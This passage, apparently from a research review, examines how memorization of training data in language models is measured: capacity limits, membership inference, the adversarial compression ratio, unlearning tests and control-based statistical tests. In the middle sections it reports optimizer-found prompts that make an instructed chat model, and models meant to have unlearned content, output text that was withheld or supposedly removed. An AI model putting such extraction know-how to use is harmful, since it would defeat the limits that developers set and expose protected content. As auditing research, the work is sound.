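Models don't memorize before learning the general rule on every task. Song and Ye trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorize all the training answers but learned the general rule straight away. Only larger models consistently memorized first, starting at around the size where memorizing random answers took less time than learning the rule. Having enough capacity to memorize the training data therefore doesn't show that a model has done so, because it may learn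 the general rule first.

Morris and colleagues also compared extraction of training text with extraction of unseen text. When the training set was very small, 32-token prompts were enough to extract every training sequence. As the training set grew, the extraction rate fell and leveled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for unseen text. They concluded that for a large training set without duplicates, generalization accounts for all successful extraction.

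This matched comparison is good evidence about the typical sequence, but it can't rule out rare exceptions. The comparison used 10,000 unseen sequences. If one percent of them were extractable, the sampling error would be about a tenth of a percentage point, so the test could easily miss one memorized sequence in 2,000 (0.05 percent). Removing the duplicates also removed the texts a model is most likely to memorize.

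### Predicting membership inference

The ratio of data to capacity also predicts how well a simple form of membership inference works. The attacker guesses that a text was in the training data if the model encodes it in few enough bits. Morris and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of the attacker's positive guesses that are right with the share of training texts the attacker finds. In their setup, a perfect attack scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.5.

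The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the membership inference scores of small models. The score stays near 1 while the dataset is small compared with the model's capacity, then drops towards 0.5 as the dataset grows. The curve closely predicted the scores of the two largest models in the study, which had 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters. The researchers did not test the capacity estimate on these two models.

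Current models are trained on far more data relative to their size. One of Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. For models like this, the curve predicts that the attack will do no better than chance on an average training text.

But an attacker may have a better method or care about an unusual text. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tests LiRA, an attack that trains additional models for comparison. LiRA can succeed on pre-trained language models, and its success varies between individual examples in ways that average rates don't show.

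### From the average to a single document

If a model with 8 billion parameters stores 29 billion bits and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 300 billion passages of 50 tokens, it can store an average of about 0.1 bit per passage. An ordinary passage of that length takes about 90 bits to encode. This calculation is not from Morris and colleagues, and it applies their figure well outside the range they measured.

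This shows that the model can't contain most of its training data. Even if it used its whole capacity for complete copies of 90-bit passages, it could store only about one in 900 of them. The conclusion would hold even if the model's true capacity were several times the estimate.

A limit on how many bits a model can store doesn't show that any particular document is absent. At the rate Llama 2 7B achieved on Wikipedia, about 1.8 bits per token, a novel of 90,000 tokens takes about 160,000 bits. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher rate. Based on a series of small models trained on educational web pages, it estimates that the average code length would approach 3.4 bits per token with unlimited computation. At that rate, the novel takes about 300,000 bits.

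A model with 70 billion parameters would have a capacity of about 250 billion bits, and the novel would take up roughly a millionth of it. The model with 8 billion parameters could store a thousand such novels in one percent of its capacity, which would lower the average for all the other passages from 0.096 bits to 0.095. No realistic measurement of the average would detect that difference. Llama 3.1 70B does hold a few books almost entirely.

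Shorter secrets are even easier to overlook. A random 128-bit encryption key would take up less than one part in 200 million of the smaller model's capacity. Only a model too small to be useful would lack the capacity to store such a key.

### Why repeated text gets a larger share

Models use more of their capacity on some training texts than on others. Morris and colleagues found that the texts their models memorized most tended to contain rare tokens, such as words in languages that seldom appeared in the training data. The reference model predicts these texts badly, so there is more to gain from memorizing them.

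Repetition makes a model more likely to memorize a text, for a similar reason. Training reduces the total code length of the training data, which includes every copy of a text. Suppose that storing a novel takes 300,000 bits of capacity. Storing it shortens the total by about 300,000 bits if the novel appears once in the training data, and by about 300 million if it appears 1,000 times. Training doesn't calculate this trade-off explicitly, but each copy pushes the weights in a similar direction, while the effect of a text seen only once can fade as the model learns from other text.

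Carlini and colleagues found that the share of text they could extract grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the most common sequence appeared twice as often as the second most common, three times as often as the third, and so on down to the hundred-thousandth. The models memorized the sequences roughly in order of frequency, so the rare ones were left out when capacity ran out.

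Wei and colleagues tested this on larger models and realistic text. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions at random places. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Memorization increased with the number of copies and was weaker in the larger training set, where the same number of copies made up a smaller share. The finished model had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and it memorized more when the texts appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

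Their results also show that a model can hold information about a passage before the passage can be extracted. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset gave significantly shorter codes to Wikipedia passages it had seen four times. A test for exact continuations found no difference at four copies and first detected one at 16.

Repeated text can also make a model worse at other tasks. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, repeated 0.1 percent of the training data 100 times, so that the copies made up a tenth of the text used in training. A model with 800 million parameters then performed like one half its size. They suspected that memorizing the repeated text used up much of the model's capacity.

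More recent results make that explanation doubtful. Chudnovsky and colleagues also devoted a tenth of training to repeated documents. For a model with 344 million parameters, repeating about 4.5 million tokens roughly 155 times did the most harm. The resulting model was only as good as one trained without repetition using two-thirds of the computation. At 3.4 bits per token, the repeated tokens contain about 15 million bits, just over one percent of the model's capacity if it can store 3.6 bits per parameter. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simple linear regression with duplicated data, which suggests that repetition distorts what a model learns even when it has room to spare.

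Removing duplicates makes memorization less likely, but a model can memorize text that appears only once in its training data. Partway through training, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all their random sequences with new ones. The models memorized the new set faster than the first, and the largest single-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some sequences after a single presentation. Random bits are artificial, but Wei and colleagues also found an effect with ordinary text. On three of the question sets they inserted, even one appearance of a question in training made models trained on 100 billion tokens answer it more accurately.

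## Memorization defined by the shortest prompt that produces a text

A guarantee against extraction has to exclude prompts that already contain the protected text, so it needs a limit on how much of the text a prompt may contain. If a three-word prompt produces a whole paragraph, most of that paragraph must have come from the model. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to define a training text as memorized if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it.

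### The adversarial compression ratio

For a model M and a text y, the adversarial compression ratio is

ACR(M, y) = tokens in y ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that makes M output y

The prompt must make the model output the text exactly under greedy decoding. The text counts as memorized if the ratio of its length to the length of the shortest such prompt, both in tokens, exceeds a threshold. Schwarzschild and colleagues set this threshold to 1 in their experiments. For the 12-token line "To be or not to be, that is the question", they found a 4-token prompt, which gives a ratio of 3.

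The definition resembles Kolmogorov complexity, with the prompt as the program and the model as the computer that runs it. Unlike the shortest program, the shortest prompt can in principle be computed, because only finitely many prompts are shorter than the text. But there are too many to check one by one, so Schwarzschild and colleagues use an optimizer to find a prompt that produces the text, then try shorter ones. The prompts it finds are mostly gibberish. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, a search takes from a few minutes to about ten hours on one graphics processor.

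Some texts have short prompts for reasons unrelated to memorization. A chatbot can count from 1 to 1,000 on request, which gives a very high ratio of output length to prompt length. Morris and colleagues make the same objection using a request to repeat the word "cat" 1,000 times. Schwarzschild and colleagues set such cases aside because they are mainly interested in creative works.

### Text that a developer has suppressed

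A developer can easily defeat the greedy extraction test by instructing or training a model to avoid exact continuations, even if the model's weights hold as much of the text as before. Schwarzschild and colleagues call this the "illusion of compliance", and they tested in three experiments whether a search for short prompts would still recover the text.

In the first experiment, they instructed Llama 2 7B Chat, a conversational model from Meta, not to give famous quotations. The model then refused a request for one, but it produced the quotation when the optimizer added a few tokens. The optimizer needed nearly as few tokens with the instruction as without it. Across five quotations, the average ratio was 6.54 without the instruction and 4.74 with it, and the ratio for every quotation stayed above 1. These ratios count only the tokens that the optimizer chose, not the fixed request for a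 famous quotation. Since an instruction doesn't change the weights, a measure of what the weights hold should give similar results in both conditions.

The second experiment used "unlearning", further training meant to remove specific content. The researchers trained Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, then trained it to forget 5 percent of the pairs. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model could not complete any of those answers exactly, but the optimizer still found short prompts that produced a considerable share of them.

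In the third case, the researchers tested a version of Llama 2 that others had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The search elicited 57 percent of a set of Harry Potter texts from the original model and 50 percent from the modified one. The modified model also answered questions about the characters correctly when asked in Russian. These answers are simpler evidence that the knowledge had survived, because a question like "Who is Severus Snape?" does not contain its own answer.

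Brief retraining can also restore suppressed text, but it changes the weights, while a prompt leaves them as they are.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that results for unlearned models depend on what counts as producing the answer. They applied two unlearning methods to a 7-billion-parameter model and searched for short prompts that led it to the right answers to multiple-choice questions. Unlearning reduced the success rate slightly when the model only had to prefer the right letter among four, and substantially when that letter had to be the most likely of all tokens. When the model had to write out the answer, one of the two methods tended to raise the success rate above that of the original model. Unlearning is unlikely to have added knowledge, so the search probably also measured something else, perhaps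 how easily a prompt can steer the model.

The ratio is also easy to explain. In *Rethinking LLM memorization*, a summary for a general audience, Schwarzschild (2024) acknowledges that probabilities might be a more natural basis for a compression measure, but argues that non-technical people will understand token counts more easily. In court, the ratio would be only one piece of evidence among several. Schwarzschild and colleagues add that a developer could manipulate a measure based on the model's own probabilities by rescaling them, which changes every code length but not the output of greedy decoding.

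### Tests on quotations, news and random strings

To check the definition, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They expected a sensible measure to count many famous quotations as memorized and unseen text as not memorized. For 100 famous quotations, the version with 1.4 billion parameters had an average ratio of 1.17, and 47 percent of the quotations had a ratio above 1. Larger versions memorized more of them. Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data had lower ratios on average, and those that counted as memorized were mostly stock sentences that appear often on the web.

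The search never found a prompt shorter than the target for Associated Press sentences published in November 2023, after the models were trained, or for 100 random strings of tokens. The result for random strings was almost certain in advance, because greedy decoding gives only one output of a given length for each prompt, and there are far fewer short prompts than longer strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, at most about one string in 32,000 can have a prompt shorter than itself.

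This counting argument doesn't rule out false positives for ordinary English, because sensible sentences are a tiny fraction of all token strings. Another result in the paper suggests that they do occur. When the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase the 100 quotations, the average ratio fell to 0.68, which they took as a sign that the ratio measures memorization of exact wording. But 11 percent of the paraphrases still had a ratio above 1, although most had presumably never appeared in the training data. Some may have shared long phrases with the originals, and the others would be false positives.

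### A remark from after the model's training

In their first-principles paper, Cooper and colleagues ran the same kind of search on Llama 2 13B with a sentence that the model can't have memorized. The basketball player Jalen Brunson said it during the 2026 NBA Finals, remarking that people may think about the worst possible scenario but then have to go and do something about it. Llama 2's pre-training data end in September 2022, according to the model card cited by Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*. Brunson's exact words take 23 tokens, and the optimizer found a 22-token prompt that produces them, a ratio of 1.05.

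For comparison, Cooper and colleagues tested a line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". The line is 17 tokens long, and the optimizer found a 14-token prompt for it, for a ratio of 1.21. The comparison shows that a ratio slightly above 1 is not enough to establish memorization, though Llama 2 may still have memorized the Gretzky line, which is widely quoted. The 2024 definition covers only training text, so it wouldn't label Brunson's remark as memorized, but this restriction doesn't help an auditor who is using the ratio to find out what a model contains.

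Cooper and colleagues had to relax the rule for success because the original software was unreliable. In 16 runs, with eight texts on each of two Llama 2 models, the software marked as successful 11 prompts that did not reproduce the text. It checked all the tokens in one pass, with the model predicting each token from the correct preceding ones. The model's calculations differ very slightly when it generates text one token at a time. The search stopped at the first prompt that passed the check, often by a tiny margin, so this difference could change one token and then those that followed. The software also generated the text but never compared it with the target. Cooper and colleagues don't claim that this error affected the published results.

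Under the relaxed rule, a prompt succeeds if the geometric mean of the target's token probabilities is at least 0.9. For a 23-token sentence, the probability of getting the whole sentence in one random sample is then at least 0.9²³, or about 9 percent. An attacker with the prompt would need at most 33 samples for a 95 percent chance of getting the sentence at least once. The rule doesn't ensure that greedy decoding produces the sentence, so the Brunson result doesn't strictly meet the 2024 definition. The result is also a single example, so it doesn't show how often unseen text would pass.

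Cooper and colleagues also point out that the original tests on unseen text used only Pythia, while the unlearning experiments used Llama 2 and Phi-1.5. Without a matched comparison on those two models, it is unclear how many of the Harry Potter texts the same search could have elicited from a model that was never trained on the books.

### Tokens and bits

A prompt with fewer tokens than a text can still hold more information than the text. *Llama 2* (2023) reports a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a freely chosen token can carry about 15 bits. Tokens in ordinary English carry far fewer. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama 2 13B has a perplexity of 4.88 on Wikipedia text and 6.47 on web pages, meaning that predicting the next token is as hard as guessing among that many equally likely options. These perplexities correspond to 2.3 and 2.7 bits per token.

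The table applies these figures to the three sentences, using the higher rate for English.

| Sentence | Tokens in text | Tokens in prompt | Ratio | Bits to encode the text | Most bits the prompt can carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To be or not to be…" | 12 | 4 | 3.0 | 32 | 60 |
| Gretzky's line | 17 | 14 | 1.21 | 46 | 210 |
| Brunson's remark | 23 | 22 | 1.05 | 62 | 329 |

The prompt for Brunson's remark could carry five times as many bits as the remark requires. An isolated sentence is harder to predict than running text, but even at twice the rate the remark takes only 124 bits. The prompt may contain fewer than 329 bits about the remark, since many other prompts might produce the same sentence. But it has room for the whole sentence, so its length can't show that any of the specific wording came from the weights. At these rates, a prompt can carry fewer bits than the text requires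 only if the ratio is above about 5.5.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) provides an extreme example. A model represents each input token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The researchers replaced the prompt with a single vector and adjusted its numbers until the model produced a chosen text. With one vector, Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99 percent accuracy, including fan fiction published after the model's release. If the vector counts as one token, the ratio of text length to prompt length for this unseen text is above 1,500.

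An ordinary user can't type such a vector, which can hold tens of thousands of bits, compared with about 15 for a token. But the experiment shows how much a model's input can determine its output without memorization. The limit was on how much information the vector could supply rather than on the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the vector supplied roughly 4,500 to 4,900 bits whether the text came from old books, new fan fiction or random words. For Pythia 1.4B, it supplied only about 800 bits for the books and fan fiction. A search that finds no short prompts for unseen text on Pythia is therefore weak evidence about models that are easier to steer.

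Feng and colleagues made a similar calculation for another test of unlearning, in which a 100-token prompt raised a model's accuracy on about 1,300 four-choice biology questions to nearly 55 percent. Storing the answers to that share of the questions would take about 1,430 bits, and a 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500. The optimizer used fewer than ten of the questions, so the prompt probably doesn't encode the other answers, but the bit count alone doesn't rule that out.

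Feng and colleagues then overtrained a small model on the test questions, optimized a prompt for it and gave the same prompt to the original model, which had not had the extra training. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent, although the prompt may have improved how it handled multiple-choice questions instead of supplying facts.

### Possible repairs

The most direct fix is to measure both the prompt and the text in bits. A text would then count as memorized only if the prompt contains fewer bits than the text's code length under a reference model that was not trained on the text. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention another model's compression rate as a possible threshold.

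The small number of short prompts limits false positives under this rule. There are about 2⁶⁰ prompts of four tokens, and greedy decoding gives one output of a given length for each. Suppose an auditor considers only outputs with a code length of at least 80 bits, meaning the reference model gives each a probability of at most 2⁻⁸⁰. Their combined probability is at most 2⁶⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻²⁰. If unseen texts follow the reference model's probabilities, fewer than one in a million will be among these outputs. This limit holds for any optimizer because it counts every four-token prompt. The reference model is again the weak point because it may give too long a code to unseen text on a specialized subject.

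The repaired rule would miss short texts that a model has learned well. To count as memorized, Gretzky's line would need a prompt of three tokens or fewer, and the line from *Hamlet* would need a prompt of one or two. Few of the quotations that counted as memorized on Pythia would be likely to meet the repaired rule.

Longer texts would give clearer evidence of memorization. A 500-token passage takes about 1,350 bits at the higher rate, and a ten-token prompt carries at most 150, so a prompt that short would show that most of the passage came from the model. One quotation from the Llama 2 Chat experiment would also pass the test if the fixed request isn't counted as part of the prompt. The quotation's 16 words are more than 20 tokens and take at least 54 bits, while the two tokens the optimizer added carry at most 30. But those two tokens included the first letters of the quotation.

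Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried a threshold based on SMAZ, a program that compresses short English strings. A text counted as memorized only if its prompt ratio was higher than the compression ratio SMAZ achieved on it, and many fewer texts met this test. This threshold accounts for some sentences being easier to compress than others. But it still compares two different kinds of ratio, because SMAZ's ratio measures the text and its compressed form in the same units, while the prompt ratio counts a predictable English token and a freely chosen one equally.

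Cooper and colleagues suggest a penalty for words that the prompt shares with the text:

text length ÷ (prompt length + λ × number of shared tokens)

The auditor chooses λ, the penalty for each shared token. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained about half of its words, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario". If the auditor counts ten shared tokens, any λ of at least 0.1 lowers the ratio to 1 or less. The prompt for Gretzky's line shared no words with it, so its ratio would stay at 1.21. Cooper and colleagues offer the penalty as an observation and have not validated it. An optimizer could avoid the penalty by using synonyms, misspellings or words from another language, which convey the text without repeating it.

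Feng and colleagues recommend giving every test a fixed "injection budget", a limit on how much information the auditor may add. This would make results easier to compare, but someone still has to choose the budget. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that counting the bits in a prompt only roughly measures how much information a model gets from it.

### Failed searches and the need for the text

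Even with these repairs, a failed search would be uninformative. The optimizer gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced their optimizer with random search, they saw the same overall pattern but found slightly worse prompts. A better optimizer could find shorter prompts than theirs. Feng and colleagues therefore treat a positive result as strong evidence that the information is present and a negative one as inconclusive. The Brunson test shows that a positive result also needs checking. A person who wants assurance that a model does not hold their medical record needs a conclusive negative result, which this method cannot provide.

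The tests on unseen news have the same weakness, because they show only that the search failed to find short prompts for those sentences. A better optimizer might find some, and a threshold of 1 would then produce more false positives even though the model had not changed.

The search also requires the text itself, because the optimizer scores each prompt by how likely it makes the target. An auditor who has someone's phone number can search for a short prompt that produces it, but a stranger who doesn't know the number can't. A stranger could ask the model for Gretzky's best-known quotation, but if the 14-token prompt were the only one that worked, guessing it at random would take about 10⁶³ attempts. The ratio therefore describes what the weights hold, while an attacker's chance of recovering the text depends on which prompts the attacker could think of.

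A text can also be easy to extract and still have a low ratio. In the usual greedy extraction test, a 50-token opening produces a 50-token continuation, which gives a ratio of 1. When Carlini and colleagues used 450 tokens of context, they extracted about twice as many passages, but the ratio for a 50-token continuation fell to 0.11. Unless the optimizer found a shorter prompt, these passages would not count as memorized under the definition, even though anyone with the preceding 450 tokens could extract them on the first try.

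## Models that reproduce text they were never trained on

A language model can sometimes complete a text word for word even when that text was left out of its training data. A long exact match is therefore not proof that the model saw the text in training, although a match of that length is very unlikely to happen by luck. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) identified texts that a model could complete, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed 40 percent of the deleted texts word for word.

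### Deleting texts and retraining

The result depends on what it means to delete a text. Liu and colleagues count a text as part of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, with any training document. For a 50-token text, n = 50 requires an exact copy, while n = 5 requires only five consecutive shared tokens. Developers use similar rules to check whether test questions appear in their training data. Meta looked for shared runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3, and OpenAI for shared runs of 50 characters for GPT-4.

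Every choice of n has a drawback. If someone changes one word in the middle of a 50-token passage, the altered copy no longer matches at n = 50. At n = 5, unrelated documents match because they share a stock phrase.

Liu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's design on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding returned the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters reproduced the next 25 tokens for 151,598 texts. The researchers then slid a 50-token window across the training data, deleted every window that shared an n-gram with any of those texts, and trained a new model on the remainder.

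| Shared run that triggered deletion | Training data kept | Texts the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 99.95% | 40.07% |
| 20 tokens | 99.38% | 7.96% |
| 10 tokens | 98.38% | 2.59% |
| 5 tokens | 69.05% | 1.09% |

Many of the texts that models still reproduced after exact copies were deleted came from web templates, such as citations of study guides and pages about the history of a surname. One text quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Liu and colleagues randomly picked six texts that models still reproduced under the three weaker filters, searched the training data for passages within 20 token edits of them, and found near-duplicates of all six. One remaining near-copy of the Sixth Amendment left out the words "speedy and public", and another left out a comma.

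The strictest filter removed nearly a third of the training data, but the model still reproduced about 1,650 of the deleted texts. Most of the paper's examples are patterns, such as the alphabet or the ten times table, that a model can continue without having memorized any particular document. Liu and colleagues found no case of a model composing an original passage that happened to match a deleted one, although they could inspect only a small sample.

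Researchers judge unlearning methods against retraining a model without the text. But even retraining doesn't guarantee that the model won't produce the text, because other people may have quoted it with small changes.

### Teaching a model a text that no document contains

Liu and colleagues then tried to produce the effect deliberately. They chose recent texts of about 250 tokens, including excerpts from a *New York Times* article and a Google blog post. For each text, they generated up to 2,000 altered versions, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original. They trained existing models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on these versions.

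Models mostly failed to learn the text when it was cut into 25-token chunks, each surrounded by random tokens, and only some succeeded with 100-token chunks. Models generally learned the text from versions with letters randomly switched between upper and lower case, which changes how the text splits into tokens, and from versions with tokens at random positions replaced by random ones. Even the smallest model could reproduce the original exactly after training on versions with half the tokens replaced.

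The noise fails to hide the text because it is different in each version. If half the tokens in each version are random, the correct token appears at any position in about half the versions, while any particular wrong token rarely appears there. A model that learns the most likely token at each position therefore learns the original text.

Liu and colleagues concluded that a model completing a text doesn't prove the text was in its training data, if being in the training data means sharing an n-gram with it. They did not argue that models produce long passages by luck. The altered versions together contain the whole text, and nobody could have made them without the original. They also acknowledged that they had not managed to get a similar result from natural data.

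### Whether near-duplicates count as training data

In their first-principles paper, Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates are training data. They count a passage as part of the training data if it is within a chosen number of edits of a training passage of the same length. By this definition, a model that recites the Sixth Amendment after exact copies were deleted has memorized one of the inexact copies. Cooper and colleagues object that both Liu and colleagues and Morris and colleagues treated texts as unseen without first excluding those that had near-duplicates in the training data.

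Liu and colleagues found the near-duplicates themselves and offered them as the explanation. Both groups therefore agree about what the model was trained on, and this part of the dispute is mostly about whether to call the near-duplicates the same text.

The constructed datasets are harder to cover with a definition, because allowing a small number of edits is not enough to include them. Cooper and colleagues allow five edits in 50 tokens when they test for near-verbatim copies of books. A 50-token passage with half its tokens replaced is about 25 edits from the original. A limit loose enough to include it would also count two surname pages from the same website as copies of each other. Measuring how much information the dataset contains about the text avoids this problem, because the altered versions together determine the text even though none of them is close to it.

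Six searches on models with at most 2.8 billion parameters are weak evidence that models don't learn texts in this way from ordinary web data that contains no close copy of them. Larger models were better at reconstructing the texts in the constructed experiments, so the answer could be different for current models.

### A test with a chosen false-positive rate

Cooper and colleagues also argue that a completion is evidence of memorization only when compared with similar text that the model can't have seen. Earlier researchers had made such comparisons informally. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) counted passages that had at least a 10 percent chance of appearing within a given number of attempts. Even with a very large number of attempts, fewer than 1 percent of unseen passages met this threshold, compared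 with more than 5 percent of training passages. They took this as confirmation that their matches were almost surely memorized, but at those rates, up to a fifth of the matches could be text the model produced because it was predictable.

*Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposed measuring the false-positive rate of each extraction method. Stronger attacks often found more text but tended to have higher false-positive rates. At the same false-positive rate, some computationally demanding methods extracted less than simple ones.

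Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test:

1. The auditor fixes the model, the prompts, the sampling rule and the score in advance. The score can be the probability that the model generates the passage. The auditor also chooses an acceptable false-positive rate α, which is the chance of claiming memorization for a passage the model never saw.
2. The auditor collects N control passages of the same kind as the passage under test, but from after the model's training cutoff, and scores them.
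3. The auditor scores the passage under test in exactly the same way and calculates its p-value.
4. If the p-value is at most α, the auditor claims that the model memorized the passage. Otherwise the auditor makes no claim.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

Suppose an auditor has 19 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The model generates the passage under test with probability 0.02 and the most likely control with probability 0.004. The passage ranks first of 20, so p = 1/20 = 0.05 and the auditor can claim memorization. If one control had a probability of 0.03, p would be 2/20 = 0.10 and the auditor could not claim memorization.

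The test works because an unseen passage, if the controls match it well, is one more draw from the same pool. Its score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places, so it comes first one time in 20, however the scores are distributed. The lowest false-positive rate the test can achieve is therefore 5 percent with 19 controls and about 0.02 percent with 5,000.

### Copying from the prompt

Cooper and colleagues tested an extreme case with the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries and told it to repeat them exactly. It succeeded for 70.1 percent of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6 percent of 3,000 later entries that were not in that data. Without the later entries as a control, an auditor could report a 70 percent extraction rate, although the model was copying from the prompt.

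Carlini and colleagues had already found false positives in their 2020 study of GPT-2. Many high-probability outputs were not memorized, and most of these repeated the same phrase. The researchers excluded "repeat after me" requests by using only short prompts, and filtered out repetitive text by comparing GPT-2's probabilities with those of a smaller model or a compression program. The matched comparison deals with both problems, because anything that makes text easy to produce whether or not the model was trained on it also raises the controls' scores. The Brunson remark is a less obvious example of such text, since a search could elicit it from a model that had never seen it.

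### False positives on short passages

Cooper and colleagues then ran the ordinary greedy extraction test on the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the model had to reproduce the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly.

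| Length of continuation | Training passages completed | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

A greedy test gives only a pass or a fail, so the auditor can't adjust the threshold. The floor is (m + 1)/(N + 1), where N is the number of controls and m is the number that the model completes. For 10-token continuations, the model completed 91 of 5,000 controls, so the floor was 92/5,001, or 1.84 percent.

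About 24 percent of the apparent extraction at 10 tokens is therefore false, judging by how often the model completes passages it never saw. The comparison doesn't identify which of the 377 completed training passages are false. At 50 tokens, the model completed 37 training passages and one control. That control contained text from before the cutoff, so even the 5 percent estimate of false extraction at this length is too high.

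Generalization explains very little of the successful extraction of 50-token continuations from OLMo 2, whereas Morris and colleagues attributed all of their successful extraction to it. The results are compatible because they had removed duplicates from their training data, while other websites often copy Wikipedia.

Scoring passages by their generation probability reveals more memorization than the greedy test. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a 10-token continuation counts as memorized only if its probability is above 0.95, because so many unseen continuations are predictable. For a 50-token continuation, the threshold is only about nine in a million. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues estimated that 1.06 percent of the 10-token continuations and 2.64 percent of the 50-token ones were memorized. The model reproduces long continuations less often, but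 they are better evidence of memorization. But a passage just above the 50-token threshold would still take more than 300,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of being extracted.

Short matches have already become an issue in copyright disputes. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that further training lets users extract large parts of copyrighted books. Because current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about citing the paper, Cooper wrote *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). Cooper objects that the paper's headline measure counts matches that are far too short (any run of five or more consecutive words), that the prompts (detailed plot summaries) may give away some of the text, and that the researchers ran no controls. The researchers did discard five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a model can also build a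 matching phrase from words scattered across a summary. The objection shows that the experiments can't establish how much of the books the models hold, but not that they hold less than the paper reports.

### Choosing the controls

The false-positive rate is reliable only to the extent that the controls match the passages being tested. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) shows how badly chosen controls can make a model appear to have memorized text. Nik Khah counted exactly how often sentences from well-known books appear in the public training data of the OLMo 2 and Pythia model families.

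Auditors often make a control by changing one word in a training sentence, such as "house" to "cottage". In more than 90 percent of such pairs, the model assigned the original a higher probability. But the difference was about the same whether the original appeared once or a hundred times in the training data. The difference came from the author's better choice of word, and an auditor who used the edited sentences as controls would have mistaken it for memorization.

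Nik Khah also tested how well a model's predictions separated 12 famous lines from controls. With edited versions as controls, a famous line scored higher than a control in 83 percent of pairs. With newly composed prose as controls, the figure rose to 94 percent. The sample is tiny, but the model and the famous lines were the same in both tests, so the change came entirely from the controls.

Text from after the cutoff avoids artificial edits but can still contain older material. Cooper and colleagues found such material in 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. Removing those 12 raised the estimated share of memorized 50-token passages from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest false-positive rate. Contaminated controls therefore lead to underestimates of memorization, and controls that are less predictable than the passages under test lead to false claims of it. To find the contaminated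 controls, an auditor has to decide how similar two passages must be to count as the same, which is also where the definitions disagree.

Sometimes no good comparison text exists. Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, so an auditor has to compare the existing ones with other mysteries or with English prose in general, and qualify the claim accordingly. A single book also isn't a random sample of passages, so for books, Cooper and colleagues set a threshold using a later book by the same author and don't certify a false-positive rate.

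### A limit on false alarms only

The chosen false-positive rate applies to each passage separately, so an auditor who tests a million unseen passages at a rate of 0.1 percent should expect about 1,000 false claims. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, with the standard correction for multiple tests, an auditor would need about five million controls to keep the chance of any false claim across 5,000 passages below 0.1 percent.

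The test also doesn't limit how much memorization it can miss, which matters more for a guarantee. All 5,000 of the earlier Wikipedia passages were in OLMo 2's training data, but about 97 percent of them fell below the threshold for 50-token continuations at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Like any failed extraction, this isn't evidence that the model hasn't memorized them. So although a newspaper can use the test to support a claim that a model memorized its article, a developer can't use it to show that the model didn't.

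## Books inside Llama 3.1 70B: what is stored and what can be sampled

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, shows signs of having memorized 68.5 percent of Dan Brown's novel *The Da Vinci Code*. Someone who prompts it with passages from the book and samples the continuations could expect to get only 12.3 percent of the text word for word, even with 100,000 attempts at each passage. Both figures come from the first-principles paper by Cooper and colleagues, who had to replace the greedy test's yes-or-no result with the probability that the model generates each passage.

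### What the greedy test misses

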